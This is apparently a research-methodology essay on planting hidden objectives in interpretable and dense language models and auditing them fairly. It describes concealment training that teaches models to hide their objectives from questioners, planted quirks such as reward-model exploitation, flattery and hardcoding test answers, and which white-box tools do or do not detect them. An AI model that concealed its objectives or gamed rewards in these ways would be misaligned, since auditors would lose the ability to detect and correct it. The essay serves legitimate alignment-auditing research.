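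DPO is hard to apply to Steerling-8B, the diffusion model with a concept module, because it needs the probability that a model assigns to a whole answer. An autoregressive model gives this exactly, as the product of the probabilities of successive tokens, but a diffusion model usually gives only an estimate. If the builders avoided this problem by using DPO on an autoregressive dense model and supervised fine-tuning on Steerling, they could end up comparing an objective in the dense model with a set of habits in Steerling.

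The third stage was concealment training, which teaches the model not to reveal its objective under questioning. After each stage, the team had an AI questioner hold 100 conversations with the model and counted how often the model mentioned the biases of reward models. After the first two stages, the questioner could get the model to reveal its objective. After concealment training, the rate fell to near zero, even when the questioner already knew the biases or could write the beginning of the model's replies. The model kept exploiting the biases as before.

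In a comparison of two architectures, the confession rate before concealment training matters as much as the rate after it. Before this training, the Llama model could explain its habits by referring to reward models, so its later failure to confess was concealment. A small readable model might never confess because it can't put its objective into words. Its final confession rate would be just as low, but the auditors would face a different task because there would be no concealed knowledge to uncover.

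### What the recipe does to a constrained model

A LoRA adapter suits a dense matrix because every entry is already in use, but it would make a weight-sparse matrix unreadable. A weight-sparse matrix is readable only because almost every entry is zero, and the adapter replaces those zeros with nonzero values.

In the most extreme models that Gao and colleagues trained, about one weight in a thousand is nonzero, so a matrix with 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns would have about 1,000 nonzero weights. The smallest possible adapter, which has rank one, consists of a column b and a row a of 1,000 numbers each, and adds b_i × a_j to the entry in row i and column j. Unless some of those numbers are exactly zero, it changes all one million entries, increasing the average number of connections per row from about one to a thousand. The model may still work, but it is now a dense transformer.

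The builders could restore the sparsity by keeping only the 1,000 largest entries after the update. If the update is small compared with the existing weights, as is usual in fine-tuning, the 1,000 old weights will still be the largest, so all 999,000 new connections disappear and only the changes to the old weights survive. If the entries of the update are all of similar size, those changes make up a thousandth of its squared magnitude, or about 3% of its length as a vector. Removing the rest would probably remove the objective too. If the update is large, some new connections displace old ones that the model was using. The circuit that closes a Python string, for example, has nine connections, and losing one of them could break it. These predictions come from arithmetic, and nobody seems to have published a test of them.

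Keeping the adapter separate from the sparse matrix doesn't help, because the auditors would see an unreadable component attached to a readable model and could guess that it contains whatever the builders planted. In a dense model, the builders can merge the adapter into the weights, leaving no separate component for the auditors to notice.

Gao and colleagues' models also contain one matrix that is dense by design, a table that adjusts the prediction of each token based on the token just before it, so that the sparse weights don't have to memorise common pairs. If the planted objective is a habit such as preferring a certain library, fine-tuning could store part of it in this table. That part would be easy to find by looking up one row, but we would learn nothing about sparse circuits from it. The builders should freeze the table while they plant the objective, or at least compare it before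 and after.

In the TopK Sparse Transformer, by contrast, sparsity survives any change to the weights, because the model still keeps only the eight highest-scoring neurons in each layer. But an adapter changes the inputs and outputs of all 8,192 neurons in a layer, so a neuron that used to fire at the moral of a story may now also fire when a fox appears. The neuron labels would then be out of date, even though the number of active neurons stayed the same.

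Before they see any audit results, the builders should decide whether to keep reviving dead neurons while they plant the objective, because this could strongly affect how easy the objective is to find. During the original training, Korznikov and colleagues checked every 1,000 steps for neurons that almost never fired and gave them new random weights. Even so, 3.5% of the neurons in the finished model are dead, or nearly 300 per layer if they are spread evenly. If the builders keep reviving dead neurons, the objective may get fresh neurons of its own, which would make it unusually easy to spot. If they stop, it has to share neurons already used for other things. One reason to continue is that reviving neurons was part of how the model was trained.

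In a model with a concept module, the planted objective risks ending up in the unknown channel. Madsen and colleagues train that channel to absorb what the labelled concepts miss. Nobody has labelled the planted objective, so if the layers below begin to represent it, training pushes it towards the unnamed concepts. An unplanned objective would probably end up there too, so this isn't a fault in the implantation, and finding the objective there is part of the auditor's job. Moving it into the named concepts to make the audit easier would be unfair.

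The concept labels can create a subtler inequality between the models. The module's training losses require these labels, so the builders have to run the planted data through Guide Labs' annotator, which assigns each passage concepts from four domains: content, tone, demographics and alignment. Documents about reward models could easily receive labels from the alignment domain. The concept model would then learn from both the text and labels that describe the objective, while the dense model would learn from the text alone. The builders should read the annotator's labels for the planted data and remove any that come close to naming the objective.

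With any of these models, the builders could also bias the result by choosing which weights to train. Training only the neurons of a TopK model would force the objective into its readable part and keep it out of the attention layers, which are as opaque as those in other models. Training only the layers below a concept module might instead keep the objective out of the readable part. The fair choice is to update every weight that the model's ordinary training would update, and to do the same in the dense model.

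### Keeping the original constraint

The simplest remedy is to plant the objective by fully fine-tuning both models, without adapters, while keeping the interpretable model under the constraint it was originally trained with.

For a weight-sparse model, this means setting the smallest weights to zero after every training step instead of once at the end, so the objective has to develop within the sparsity limit. A missing connection goes back to zero unless it grows larger than the smallest surviving weight in a single step. In the original training, the limit tightened gradually, which gave useful connections time to develop, but fine-tuning starts with the model already sparse. At learning rates as low as those in the replication (0.00002 for the documents and 0.0000005 for DPO), the set of connections would probably hardly change, and training could only adjust the strength of existing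 ones. The builders could raise the learning rate, or loosen the limit and tighten it again, but both put more of the old circuits at risk.

Guide Labs kept the interpretability losses on through instruction tuning and nearly all of mid-training (the stage between pretraining and instruction tuning) for Steerling, a concept-module model. But that was ordinary training on a wide mixture of data. No published work seems to have planted a hidden objective in a concept-module, TopK or weight-sparse model in this way.

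### Mixing the objective into the original training

The builders could plant the objective during an ordinary training stage instead of adding a separate one. Szablewski and colleagues repeated the DPO stage of OLMo2-1B, a small model whose training data are all public, after changing part of the data to instil a quirk. For a preference for Italian food, they rewrote existing examples. For false facts about baking cakes, they generated new pairs of answers, and for a fixation on submarines, they added suitable examples from outside the dataset. The model then learned the quirk along with the stage's usual training. They chose this method because it is closer to how an unwanted behaviour might arise in practice.

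Planting the objective in the original training data is attractive for an interpretable-by-design model because the constraint applies throughout training and nothing has to be repaired afterwards. It also takes little compute for the small models. The builders could replace the same few thousand stories in the training data of the Sparse Transformer and its dense counterpart with stories in which a fox settles a quarrel. They could test generalisation by leaving out one kind of quarrel, such as arguments about whose turn it is.

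Most organisations could not repeat pretraining for a model of Steerling's size. Mid-training used 150 billion tokens, an eighth of the number used in pretraining, so repeating it would take roughly 20,000 GPU-hours if each token needs the same compute as in pretraining. Instruction tuning takes far less compute, and Guide Labs used a public dataset for it. The dense twin needs instruction tuning anyway, so the builders could add the planted examples to that dataset and train both models on it. They would still have to check whether the objective generalises, because instruction tuning is supervised fine-tuning, the method that failed to generalise in the replication.

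The drawback is that no copy of the model exists from just before the planting. To give the auditors a reference model, the builders have to train a clean copy of each model on the unmodified data, which doubles the compute needed for that stage.

### Grafting

A newer method tries to get the benefits of early training at the price of fine-tuning. Nutter, Roytburg and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-training Interventions, Ex Post Facto*, start from the observation that most researchers train synthetic documents into a finished chat model, as the replication did, although the documents resemble pretraining data. Their alternative, called grafting, trains the adapter on the base model (the version from before the chat training) and then adds it to the chat model:

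θ_grafted = θ_chat + Δ

where θ stands for a model's weights and Δ is the change that the documents made to the base model. The result approximates a model that read the documents first and had its chat training afterwards, without anyone having to repeat the chat training.

They tested grafting with four of the AuditBench quirks on Qwen3-14B and Llama 3.3 70B. After the usual method, direct training on the documents, Qwen gave Harry Potter a 55% chance of being a real person, compared with 1% for the untouched model and 25% for the grafted one. The directly trained models also lost the ability to tell real companies and drugs from invented ones, even when these had nothing to do with the documents. This is a problem for an audit, because auditors who find that a chat model treats Harry Potter as real have a clue that it was trained on fiction. If the effect is stronger in one of the two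 architectures, the auditors of that model have a better clue.

Grafting can also weaken the planted behaviour. On Llama, the behaviour scored 42.5 out of 100 after grafting and 74.6 after direct training, compared with 27.2 for the untouched model. Concealment training reduced the gap between the two methods to about two points, perhaps because some of its examples also show the behaviour. When Nutter and colleagues grafted a change learned from bad medical advice in chat form, it had almost no effect at normal strength. They had to multiply the change by about three before the misbehaviour appeared as often as after direct training.

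For comparison, they also trained a model on the documents early, mixing documents about animal welfare into the mid-training of Qwen3-14B and then giving it a modest amount of chat training. That model could still tell real things from invented ones almost as well as before, which suggests that the confusion comes from training on the documents late. Grafting avoided only about a third of the confusion in this test, so it is a partial substitute for early training.

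Grafting is no use for the weight-sparse and TopK models because they have never had any chat training. Nobody has tried it on a pair of models with and without a concept module, but it could work there, since a base version and a chat version of each would exist. However, the concept module selects the 32 strongest named concepts at each position, and a change learned on the base version might lead the chat version to select different concepts.

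### Distilling both models from one teacher

The last remedy is to plant the objective in a third model, the teacher, and train both targets, the students, to imitate its answers to a large set of prompts. This is called distillation. Szablewski and colleagues made 96 students this way, adjusting the training to match each student's expression rate to its teacher's, and only one was incoherent.

They always took the teacher and the student from different model families to avoid subliminal learning, in which a student picks up traits of its teacher from text that doesn't visibly contain them. This effect depends on the two sharing a base model. For the same reason, the teacher here should have an architecture and base model that neither target shares. If the teacher were a copy of the dense target, that target might absorb more from the transcripts than the interpretable one could.

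Distillation has the advantage of training both students on exactly the same text, and it works with any model that can do supervised fine-tuning, including a diffusion model. But the students learn only from the teacher's outputs. A teacher that conceals its objective well never mentions reward models, so its students might learn to put chocolate in recipes without learning the reason for it. The builders could first train both students on the synthetic documents, then leave some biases out of the transcripts to test whether the students exploit them anyway. Distillation also tends to make a quirk harder to detect with white-box tools, at least in dense models. This doesn't undermine the comparison if it affects both students equally, but there is no evidence on whether it does.

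| Method | Main advantage | Main risk | Evidence on interpretable-by-design models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning under the original constraint | Keeps the readable model under its own rules | New connections may not form in a weight-sparse model | Ordinary instruction tuning of Steerling, but no planted objective |
| Mixing into the original training | Nothing to repair afterwards | Costly for large models, and needs a separate clean copy | None |
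| Grafting | Less damage to what the chat model already knew | Weaker expression in some models | None |
| Distillation from a common teacher | Identical text for both models, whatever their design | May pass on habits without the objective | None |

For the toy models, mixing the objective into the original training is clearly the best choice, because it takes little enough compute to be practical and leaves the constraint intact. For a pair of autoregressive models, one with a concept module and one without, the builders could run the three stages of the replication on both with full fine-tuning, keeping the module's losses on. If they have the resources for a second pair, they should plant the objective in it by distillation. If the readable model had an advantage under both methods, it would be much harder to attribute that advantage to how the objective was planted.

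### Measuring the damage

Whatever method they use, the builders should measure how readable each model is before and after they plant the objective. If a sparse model loses most of its readability in the process, auditing it provides little evidence about sparse models. The auditors would do badly, and the organisers might wrongly conclude that the architecture doesn't help.

The builders can use Guide Labs' four measures unchanged for the concept-module model: how well the module detects labelled concepts, how much the known and unknown concepts overlap, how much of each prediction passes through concepts, and whether each concept's vector points towards matching words. They need all four because one measure can miss a change that another detects. During Steerling's mid-training, the overlap score improved and the share of predictions passing through concepts rose from 0.851 to 0.876. During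 instruction tuning, the share rose again, to 0.893, but the overlap score worsened.

The builders can repeat the neuron-label test on the TopK model, which scored 0.866 before the planting. They should ideally write new descriptions to check whether the neurons are still readable, and also use the old descriptions to predict the new activations, to check whether the neurons still mean what they did before. A model could pass the first test and fail the second, and the old labels would then mislead an auditor who relied on them.

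The published test's sample of 100 neurons is too small to detect a slight fall in the score. If the builders drew a new sample of 100 after planting the objective, the score would have to fall by about 0.06 before they could distinguish the fall from chance. With 1,000 neurons, they could detect a fall of about 0.02.

For a weight-sparse model, the natural measure is the average size of the circuits for Gao and colleagues' 20 Python tasks, along with the fraction of nonzero weights. The builders could also check individual neurons. *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (2026) describes running an automatic labelling system on one of the released weight-sparse models. The system looked for neurons that respond to each of 16 categories, had a language model guess what each neuron detects, and tested the guesses on new prompts. The guesses were right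 75% of the time. The system had picked these neurons for their strong responses, so 75% is not an estimate for the whole network, but the builders could run the same procedure twice and compare the results.

The dense model needs the same checks, because planting the objective can damage it too. If the auditors will use an SAE trained on the original model, the builders should check that it still reconstructs the altered model's activations as accurately. They should also test general ability in both models, because a badly damaged model is no longer a fair example of a dense transformer. In Nutter and colleagues' comparison with real mid-training, direct training on the documents cut Qwen's score on grade-school mathematics from 82% to 3%, while the grafted model scored 65%.

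The builders need a control to find the cause of any damage. Nutter and colleagues trained one by replacing each synthetic document with ordinary text of the same length. Doing this in both architectures would separate the effect of the objective from the effect of more training. If the control loses as much readability as the model with the objective, the training procedure caused the loss, and the builders should change that procedure. If only the model with the objective loses readability, and the loss persists when the builders plant the objective under the original constraint, it may be a real weakness of the architecture, and they should report it as a result.

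None of these measures shows how readable the objective itself is. The Sparse Transformer has 40,960 neurons, so a random sample of 100 would probably miss a handful that carry the objective. The measures should leave this question to the audit, and the builders must not adjust the models to make the objective equally readable in both.

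## Giving both models comparable tools

Auditors can examine a model only through their tools, so comparing two models also compares the tools available for each. Many more tools exist for dense transformers. Besides SAEs, researchers have built "lenses" that translate a middle layer's activations into words, and have trained language models to describe activations in plain English. An interpretable-by-design model may come with only the viewer its developers built for their own analysis.

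The new model's neurons or concepts already serve as its dictionary, but an auditor can't readily use it until someone labels the entries, decides which ones the auditor should see, and builds a way to search them. The Sparse Transformer, for example, has 40,960 neurons to label. Either model could do worse in the audit because its tools are immature, and the result would look just like a difference in readability.

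### How much the packaging of a tool matters

The best evidence comes from AuditBench, a set of 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B in which Sheshadri and colleagues planted 14 behaviours, each in four ways. The behaviours include flattering every user and quietly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. The team trained every model not to admit to its planted behaviour. The auditor was an AI agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5, which could chat with the target and use at most one other tool. After writing 25,000 tokens, it had to name ten candidate behaviours, and the audit succeeded if another model judged that one of them was right. The team ran 16 audits of every model with each of 13 tool configurations, more than 11,000 in all.

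| What the agent had besides ordinary chat | Successful audits |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| Prefilling, simulated user turns or text completion, operated by the agent itself | 34.5–35.0% |
| Prefilling, with a helper model writing the prompts | 51.6% |
| Simulated user turns, with a helper model | 53.2% |
| Text completion, with a helper model | 58.0% |
| Steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

Prefilling forces the target to begin its reply with chosen words. With simulated user turns, the target writes the user's next message instead of its own. With text completion, it continues raw text outside any chat. Steering adds a vector to the target's activations, here one meant to make the target more honest.

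The helper only writes varied inputs and runs them in batches of 20 or 100, so it gives the agent no new access to the target. Even so, adding it to text completion raised success by about 23 percentage points. If the organisers gave one architecture a tool with such a helper and the other the same tool without one, they could create a gap of that size between two equally readable models.

White-box tools did less well. SAEs and the logit lens, which applies the model's output matrix to a middle layer, helped little with any group of models. In the group where white-box tools worked best, the five averaged 46.9%, compared with 40.2% for chat alone. In the groups with the stronger concealment training, their average was slightly below that of chat alone.

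The agent often failed to use evidence its tools surfaced, which Sheshadri and colleagues call the tool-to-agent gap. When the target was a model that cheats on programming tests by hardcoding the answers, the SAE showed a feature about the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, but the agent kept asking generic questions about puzzles and code. In two thirds of the audits that offered a text completion tool, the agent never used it. Tools can also waste an auditor's time. Models steered towards honesty often produced false confessions, which the agent then investigated.

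Haiku 4.5 is a small model, and a more capable agent or a human auditor might close some of this gap. But the obstacles would probably be worse with an unfamiliar viewer for an unfamiliar architecture, so the organisers should test both whether a tool's output contains the answer and whether auditors can use the tool.

### Language models that explain activations

The strongest white-box tools in AuditBench included activation oracles. An activation oracle is a copy of the target model that researchers have fine-tuned to answer questions about activations. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, run the target on a prompt, record its activations at one layer, and put them into a question for the oracle, such as "What is this person's favorite food?" The question includes placeholder tokens. At each placeholder they take the oracle's own activation h and add the recorded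 vector v, rescaled to the same length as h:

h′ = h + ‖h‖ · v / ‖v‖

The oracle is trained on about a million examples. Some are questions about the instructions a model received, some are yes-or-no questions about a text, and the rest require the oracle to produce the words just before or after the recorded activations. All the training activations come from the original model, but the oracle also works on fine-tuned copies not used in its training. Karvonen and colleagues tried it on 20 models, each trained to hint at a secret word without saying it. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier white-box method.

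An activation oracle also answers when it is only guessing. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) lists hallucination and vagueness among the early oracles' problems, and reports that better conversational training data, activations from several layers and a stronger injection reduce both. An auditor could therefore get noticeably better answers about the same dense model in the summer of 2026 than a few months earlier.

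Another recent tool does not need questions with known answers. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train one model to describe an activation in words and a second to rebuild the activation from the description alone. The reward for a description rises as the rebuilt activation gets closer to the original. The descriptions read like ordinary prose but sometimes contain false details, such as the name of a king the text never mentioned. Agents with this tool found the root cause of the 2025 game model's behaviour more effectively than agents with the baseline tools.

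The recipe for training an oracle might also work on one of the readable models, Steerling-8B, a diffusion model with a concept module, because it consists mostly of ordinary transformer layers, although nobody seems to have tried it. This would take very little compute, since training an oracle took 10 GPU-hours for a dense model of that size and 90 for Llama 3.3 70B. The weight-sparse and TopK models can't answer questions, so a different language model would have to explain their activations. Karvonen and colleagues cite earlier work that did this successfully, but also a finding that models explain their own internals better than another model can. For a fair comparison, the organisers would then have to use an outside explainer for the dense counterpart as well.

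### Why the SAE should not read the planted documents

In the 2025 game, the interpretability auditors used an SAE whose training text included the synthetic documents that taught the target its objective. This made the tool much more useful than an ordinary SAE. An SAE assigns its dictionary entries to whatever most reduces its reconstruction error. If thousands of its training texts describe the biases of reward models, it will probably devote entries to them, and an auditor browsing the dictionary will find the objective named there. Whoever prepares such a tool has to know which documents teach the objective, which is close to what the auditors are supposed to find out.

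The replication on Llama lacked this help. Its SAE was trained only on ordinary chat, and the one relevant feature was polysemantic. To find it, Sheshadri and colleagues summed each feature's activation at the marker that opens the assistant's turn, over all the prompts from their preference training, and examined the 20 features with the highest totals. The relevant feature also activated on the planted documents, including mentions of the fictional Oxford study they describe. This suggests that training had linked the model's habits to the documents' claims about reward models.

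But the researchers already knew the biases when they picked it out of 20 candidates, and an auditor would not know them. So the finding is good evidence that an ordinary SAE can contain a trace of the objective, though it does little to show that an auditor would find that trace.

Defenders of the dense model could object that this rule is one-sided because it makes the SAE the only dictionary not trained on the planted documents. The neurons of a TopK model, or the concepts in a concept module, are part of the model, so they necessarily learn from those documents.

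A reasonable compromise is to train the SAE on the finished dense model, after the builders have planted the objective, but using only general text. The SAE can then adapt to any change in the model's activations, while its training text gives no hint of the objective's subject. A real auditor could train an SAE the same way. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that their agents could succeed with natural language autoencoders when neither the agents nor the tool had access to the planted training data, which suggests that this restriction need not severely weaken the audit of the dense model.

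### Running one procedure on both models

One way to try to avoid the problem is to use exactly the same tool on both models. For example, *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* describes an automatic procedure for trying to explain single weights and reports the results for two sparse and two dense models.

The procedure sets one weight to zero and records where in a body of text the model's predictions change most. A language model reads those passages and proposes up to 100 short rules for when the weight matters, each written as a Python function. One rule that it found for a weight in Gao and colleagues' sparse model is simply that the current word is "import" or "from". To test a rule f, the procedure removes the weight everywhere except where the rule applies, and calculates how much of the damage this undoes:

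recovery(f) = 1 − (L_f − L_0) / (L_removed − L_0)

L_0 is the loss of the intact model, L_removed is the loss without the weight, and L_f is the loss when the weight is active only where the rule applies. The procedure repeats the test with the rule reversed, which should undo almost none of the damage from removing the weight. A weight counts as explained if the rule undoes at least 75% of the damage, its reverse undoes at most 25%, and the rule applies to no more than half of the text. A stricter version requires the rule to hold reliably across ten new samples of text.

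| Model | Explained on the original text | Explained reliably on new text |
|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues' weight-sparse model (Python code) | 37.3% | 15.0% |
| Weight-sparse model trained on simple stories | 21.4% | 9.6% |
| Dense model with the same architecture and stories | 13.2% | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m, a small general dense model | 12.0% | 0.4% |

All percentages are of nonzero weights. The two story models are the fairest pair to compare. The sparse model's percentage is only 1.6 times the dense model's on the original text, but more than six times on new text, because most of the rules for dense weights reflected coincidences in the passages that suggested them. Testing the rules on new text is therefore worth doing in any comparison of tools across architectures. Replacing the language model that writes the rules changed the percentages by up to 30 points but never changed the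 order of the four models.

This is strong evidence that single weights are easier to explain in sparse models. It is much weaker evidence about auditing, even though the procedure is identical for all four models. A dense model spreads its computation over so many weights that removing one rarely has much effect, so nobody would audit it that way. Using the same tool on both models is unfair if the tool suits only one of them. An SAE would instead favor the dense model, since it would add little to an audit of a TopK model.

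The rules also rarely span more than two or three words, so they could reveal a preference for a particular Python library but would be unlikely to reveal an objective such as pleasing reward models.

A better standard is to give both groups of auditors tools that do the same job, even if the tools work differently. When one model has a concept module and the other doesn't, the organisers could train an SAE on the dense model's final hidden state, with as many features as the module has concepts. Both groups would then get a browser that lists the active concepts or features at each word, their labels and their contributions to the next word. Oracles and lenses would run on both models, since the layers below the module are ordinary. For the TopK pair, the browser would show neurons in one model and SAE features in the other, with labels written by the same language model from the same number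 of passages. Using the same browser would also make it harder for auditors to guess which kind of model they have.

### Measuring the gain from white-box tools

Even with perfectly matched tools, the raw success rates aren't comparable, because one model may be easier to catch by talking to it. It might conceal the objective less skilfully or show it in more of its ordinary answers. To separate this from how readable each model's internals are, the organisers also need to audit both models without white-box tools. They can then calculate how much the tools raise the success rate for each model, and subtract the dense model's increase from the interpretable model's.

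As a hypothetical example, suppose auditors find the planted objective in the interpretable model 70% of the time with white-box tools and 40% of the time without them. In the dense model, they find it 65% of the time with the tools and 20% of the time without them.

| | Without white-box tools | With white-box tools | Uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretable model | 40% | 70% | 30 points |
| Dense model | 20% | 65% | 45 points |
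| Interpretable minus dense | 20 points | 5 points | −15 points |

With white-box tools, the interpretable model's auditors led by 5 points. They already led by 20 points without the tools, so the tools added 15 points more for the dense model. Comparing only the audits with tools shows which model is easier to audit that way, but measuring how much the tools help also requires audits without them.

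The baseline has to be strong. Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) argue in *Pando* that a white-box tool can appear to work when it has only found something that better prompting would also have revealed. They trained 720 copies of a small model to make yes-or-no decisions by secret rules, such as approving a request only when logging is off. An agent saw ten decisions, sometimes with a tool's output, and had to predict others. When the model had learned to explain its rule truthfully, asking for its reason worked at least as well as every white-box method. When it gave no explanation or a false one, the best methods, which trace how strongly each part of the input affects the answer, added 3 to 5 points, while SAEs gave no reliable improvement.

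Zhong and colleagues also prove a limit on the possible gain. Let D be the record of the conversation, V the model's own explanation, W the output of the tool, X a new input and Y the model's answer to it. For an ideal predictor,

0 ≤ uplift ≤ √(½ · I(Y; W | D, V, X))

where I is the conditional mutual information, the amount that W reveals about Y beyond what D, V and X already reveal. If the conversation gives everything away, I is zero and even a perfect tool adds nothing. The lower limit applies only to ideal predictors, who can ignore a useless tool. AuditBench's agent did worse with some tools than without them, so organisers should not treat a negative uplift as a mistake in the data.

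In the two-model experiment, the audits without white-box tools should therefore still include the best black-box tools, with a helper model to write prompts. Audits with and without white-box tools should also have the same time and budget. If the baseline audits use only a chat interface, part of the uplift attributed to white-box tools may be uplift that a good prompting tool would also have provided.

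### When there is little room to improve

Uplift adjusts for different baseline success rates, but it doesn't make the two models' gains fully comparable. Tools can add at most 60 points if auditors already catch a model 40% of the time, but up to 80 if they catch it 20% of the time. In the example, white-box tools turned 50% of the failures into successes for the interpretable model and 56% for the dense one, so the dense model's lead is smaller as a share of failures than in percentage points.

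Which model improves more can depend on how improvement is measured. Suppose success rises from 60% to 90% for the interpretable model and from 20% to 60% for the dense one. The dense model gains more in percentage points (40 against 30), but the interpretable model eliminates a larger share of its failures (75% against 50%). If improvement is measured by the odds of success, meaning successes divided by failures, the difference disappears, because the odds rise sixfold in both models. There is no way to calculate which measure is correct, because each defines equal improvement differently.

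The organisers should choose one scale before they see any results, and publish all four success rates so that readers can try the others. Better still, they can avoid the problem by making the objective hard to find through conversation in both models, and about equally hard. The builders can check this in advance, with little effort, by measuring how often each model puts its planted bias into words. *How to train your model organism* found that this rate was closely related to the success of black-box audits across 163 model organisms (a rank correlation of 0.79). The builders can then strengthen the concealment training of whichever model states its bias more often.

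The task shouldn't be so hard that nobody succeeds even with white-box tools, since two uplifts of zero wouldn't distinguish the models. A pilot on practice models can show whether the difficulty is about right. Comparing uplifts is also less precise than comparing success rates directly, because it depends on four success rates instead of two, each with its own error.

### Freezing the toolkit

The organisers should fix the list of tools, with version numbers and default settings, before anyone opens the test models. Otherwise a team struggling with one model will improve its tools halfway through, and the later audits of that model will not be comparable with the earlier ones. Auditors can still write their own small scripts, as long as the organisers record them.

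Both toolkits need development before the freeze, and AuditBench shows how much work this can take. Its SAE tool ran the target on 50 fixed prompts and took the 50 strongest features at every position, which is far too much for an agent to read. AuditBench therefore had a language model discard features about grammar, score whether the remaining ones at each position formed a coherent theme, and drop positions that scored below 0.4. A lower threshold let in too much noise, and a higher one removed too much evidence. An interpretable model's viewer without similar tuning would be at a serious disadvantage.

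Nobody can give a new architecture the years of research that dense models have had, but the organisers can give each side the same number of engineering hours and the same amount of computation from the start of the project. Both sides could use part of this allocation to tune their tools automatically. In their work on behaviours that nobody had planted, Karvonen and colleagues had Claude Fable 5 spend a night improving the prompts and settings for each tool. This didn't improve their results, but running the same overnight search for both architectures would at least rule out the complaint that only one side's tools had been tuned.

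The same work suggests a technique worth teaching to both groups, which is to look for active concepts that the conversation gives no reason for. Karvonen and colleagues explain that a planted quirk often appears in a tool's output as content with no source in the prompt. The technique should work as well with a list of named concepts as with SAE features. This tendency of planted quirks may also be why tools do better on planted behaviours than on natural ones.

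All this development has to happen on models outside the test, with different objectives and in both architectures. AuditBench set aside 12 models for this purpose, and its results show why the separation matters. The SAE tool's most striking success was on a model that is sceptical of AI regulation. The agent identified this behaviour in 1 of 16 audits with chat alone, 8 with SAEs and 14 with activation oracles. However, Sheshadri and colleagues had tuned their tools on a group of models that included this one. The tools may well have worked without that tuning, and helper-written prompts succeeded in 15 of 16 audits, but none of these results comes from a clean test.

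An equal computing budget for the two audits is hard to define. AuditBench limited the number of tokens that the agent wrote but did not count the output of its tools, so an agent with a tool that produced long outputs received more information within the same limit. *How to train your model organism* instead counts each request for a white-box reading as two of the auditing agent's turns. The organisers should set a total that covers the auditor's own work, the helper models and the tools. The computation used to train an SAE belongs in the dense model's development budget. The extra computation used to train a sparse model is due to its architecture, and a buyer would want to see it stated next to the audit result.

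### Whether to supply a reference model

Auditors who have a reference model, a copy from before the objective was planted, can look for differences between it and the audited model. This can help a great deal with any architecture, but it may help most with a weight-sparse one.

Gao and colleagues define an edge as a nonzero entry in a weight matrix, connecting two nodes such as a neuron and a channel. A matrix with 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns might have only 1,000 nonzero entries. If the builders keep it equally sparse when they plant the objective, at most 2,000 entries can change, whatever method they use, because there are only 1,000 old edges and at most 1,000 new ones. An auditor could list every change, sort the list by size, and start with the new edges. If the objective is a preference for one Python library, a stronger edge into a neuron that detects the word "import" would be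 an excellent clue. In a dense matrix of the same size, ordinary fine-tuning changes nearly all of the million entries by a small amount, so a list of changes is useless.

That is only arithmetic, and nobody seems to have tried it in an audit. Dense models also have comparison tools that don't depend on such a list. Karvonen and colleagues gave their oracle the difference between the activations of a fine-tuned model and its original, and the oracle's output often identified the subject of the fine-tuning, such as risky financial advice. *Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing* describes a method that subtracts the original model's weights from the fine-tuned model's and keeps only the strongest direction in each matrix. On AuditBench, this did much better than earlier methods on models that learned their behaviour from documents, but barely better than the baseline on models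 that learned it from example conversations.

A single direction can sometimes summarise many small changes in a dense model. But AuditBench planted its behaviours with LoRA adapters, which confine each change to a limited number of directions from the start. Full fine-tuning, the fairer method for comparing architectures, has no such limit, so a single direction may summarise its changes less well.

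The main audits should therefore not use a reference model. With one, the auditors would be testing how easy it is to read a *change* in each architecture, which is a different property from how easy it is to read the model. An outside auditor who receives only a finished system would not have a reference either. A company that audits its own models does have earlier versions, so if the organisers care about that case, they should run it as a separate condition and supply a reference for both models.

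### Equal tools or the best tools

To compare architectures, the organisers should give both sides tools that do the same jobs and have had the same amount of development. If they instead want to compare each model together with its tools, they should let each side use the best tools it has.

| | To compare architectures | To compare packages |
|---|---|---|
| White-box tools | The same functions for both models | The best available for each |
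| Development before the freeze | Equal hours and computation | Existing tools as they are, with equal time to adapt them |
| Reference model | None, or a separate condition | Only if the buyer would have one |
| Main result | The difference in uplift | Success with all tools, and its cost |

Neither arrangement is neutral. Equal tools favour the dense model if the list of common functions comes from research on SAEs. A sparse model's distinctive strength is that an auditor can follow its circuits edge by edge, and the list may omit this because the dense model has no counterpart. The organisers could instead include circuit tracing for both models and let the auditors find out how useful it is in each. The best-tools comparison goes out of date quickly, because a better oracle or viewer could reverse the result within months.

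With enough auditors, the organisers can run both comparisons on the same two models. Each model needs one group without white-box tools, one with the matched toolkit and one with the best toolkit available for it. Comparing the last two groups would show how much mature tools improve the audit of each model. If auditors do well on the dense model only with its best tools, there is a case for investing in tools for the interpretable model. If they do just as well with the matched toolkit, better tools for the interpretable model are less likely to change the outcome.

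## Assigning auditors of unequal skill

Two teams with identical tools can get different results because one team is better at auditing. If the better team audits the interpretable model, the organisers may mistakenly attribute its better result to the architecture.

Auditors differ in general skill and in architecture-specific skill. General skill helps with any model and includes thinking of good hypotheses, designing prompts to test them, and abandoning a false lead in time. Architecture-specific skill helps with only one kind of model. For example, someone who has worked with SAEs for two years has learned when to distrust a feature's label, but may never have traced a circuit through a weight-sparse model.

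Randomly assigning teams to models balances general skill on average, but not in every experiment. If two of eight teams are outstanding and each model gets four teams, there is a 43% chance (3 in 7) that both outstanding teams get the same model. The organisers can reduce this risk by having every team audit a practice model first, pairing teams with similar results, and tossing a coin to decide which team in each pair gets which model.

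Random assignment can't correct for architecture-specific skill if nearly all auditors have the same background. Suppose nine in ten learned on dense transformers and the rest on interpretable models, and that experience with a model's architecture adds 20 percentage points to an auditor's chance of success. An even split puts 90% dense-trained auditors in both groups. Familiarity adds 18 points to the dense model's success rate and only 2 to the interpretable model's, which gives the dense model a false lead of 16 points. Recruiting more auditors from the same pool would make the estimate more precise but wouldn't remove this bias.

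This seriously biases a comparison of architectures. It matters less for a comparison of packages, because a buyer today would hire auditors from the same pool.

### How much auditors differ

Nobody seems to have measured how much people differ in their skill at auditing a model's internals. The 2025 auditing game had only four teams, which is too few to show how much they differ.

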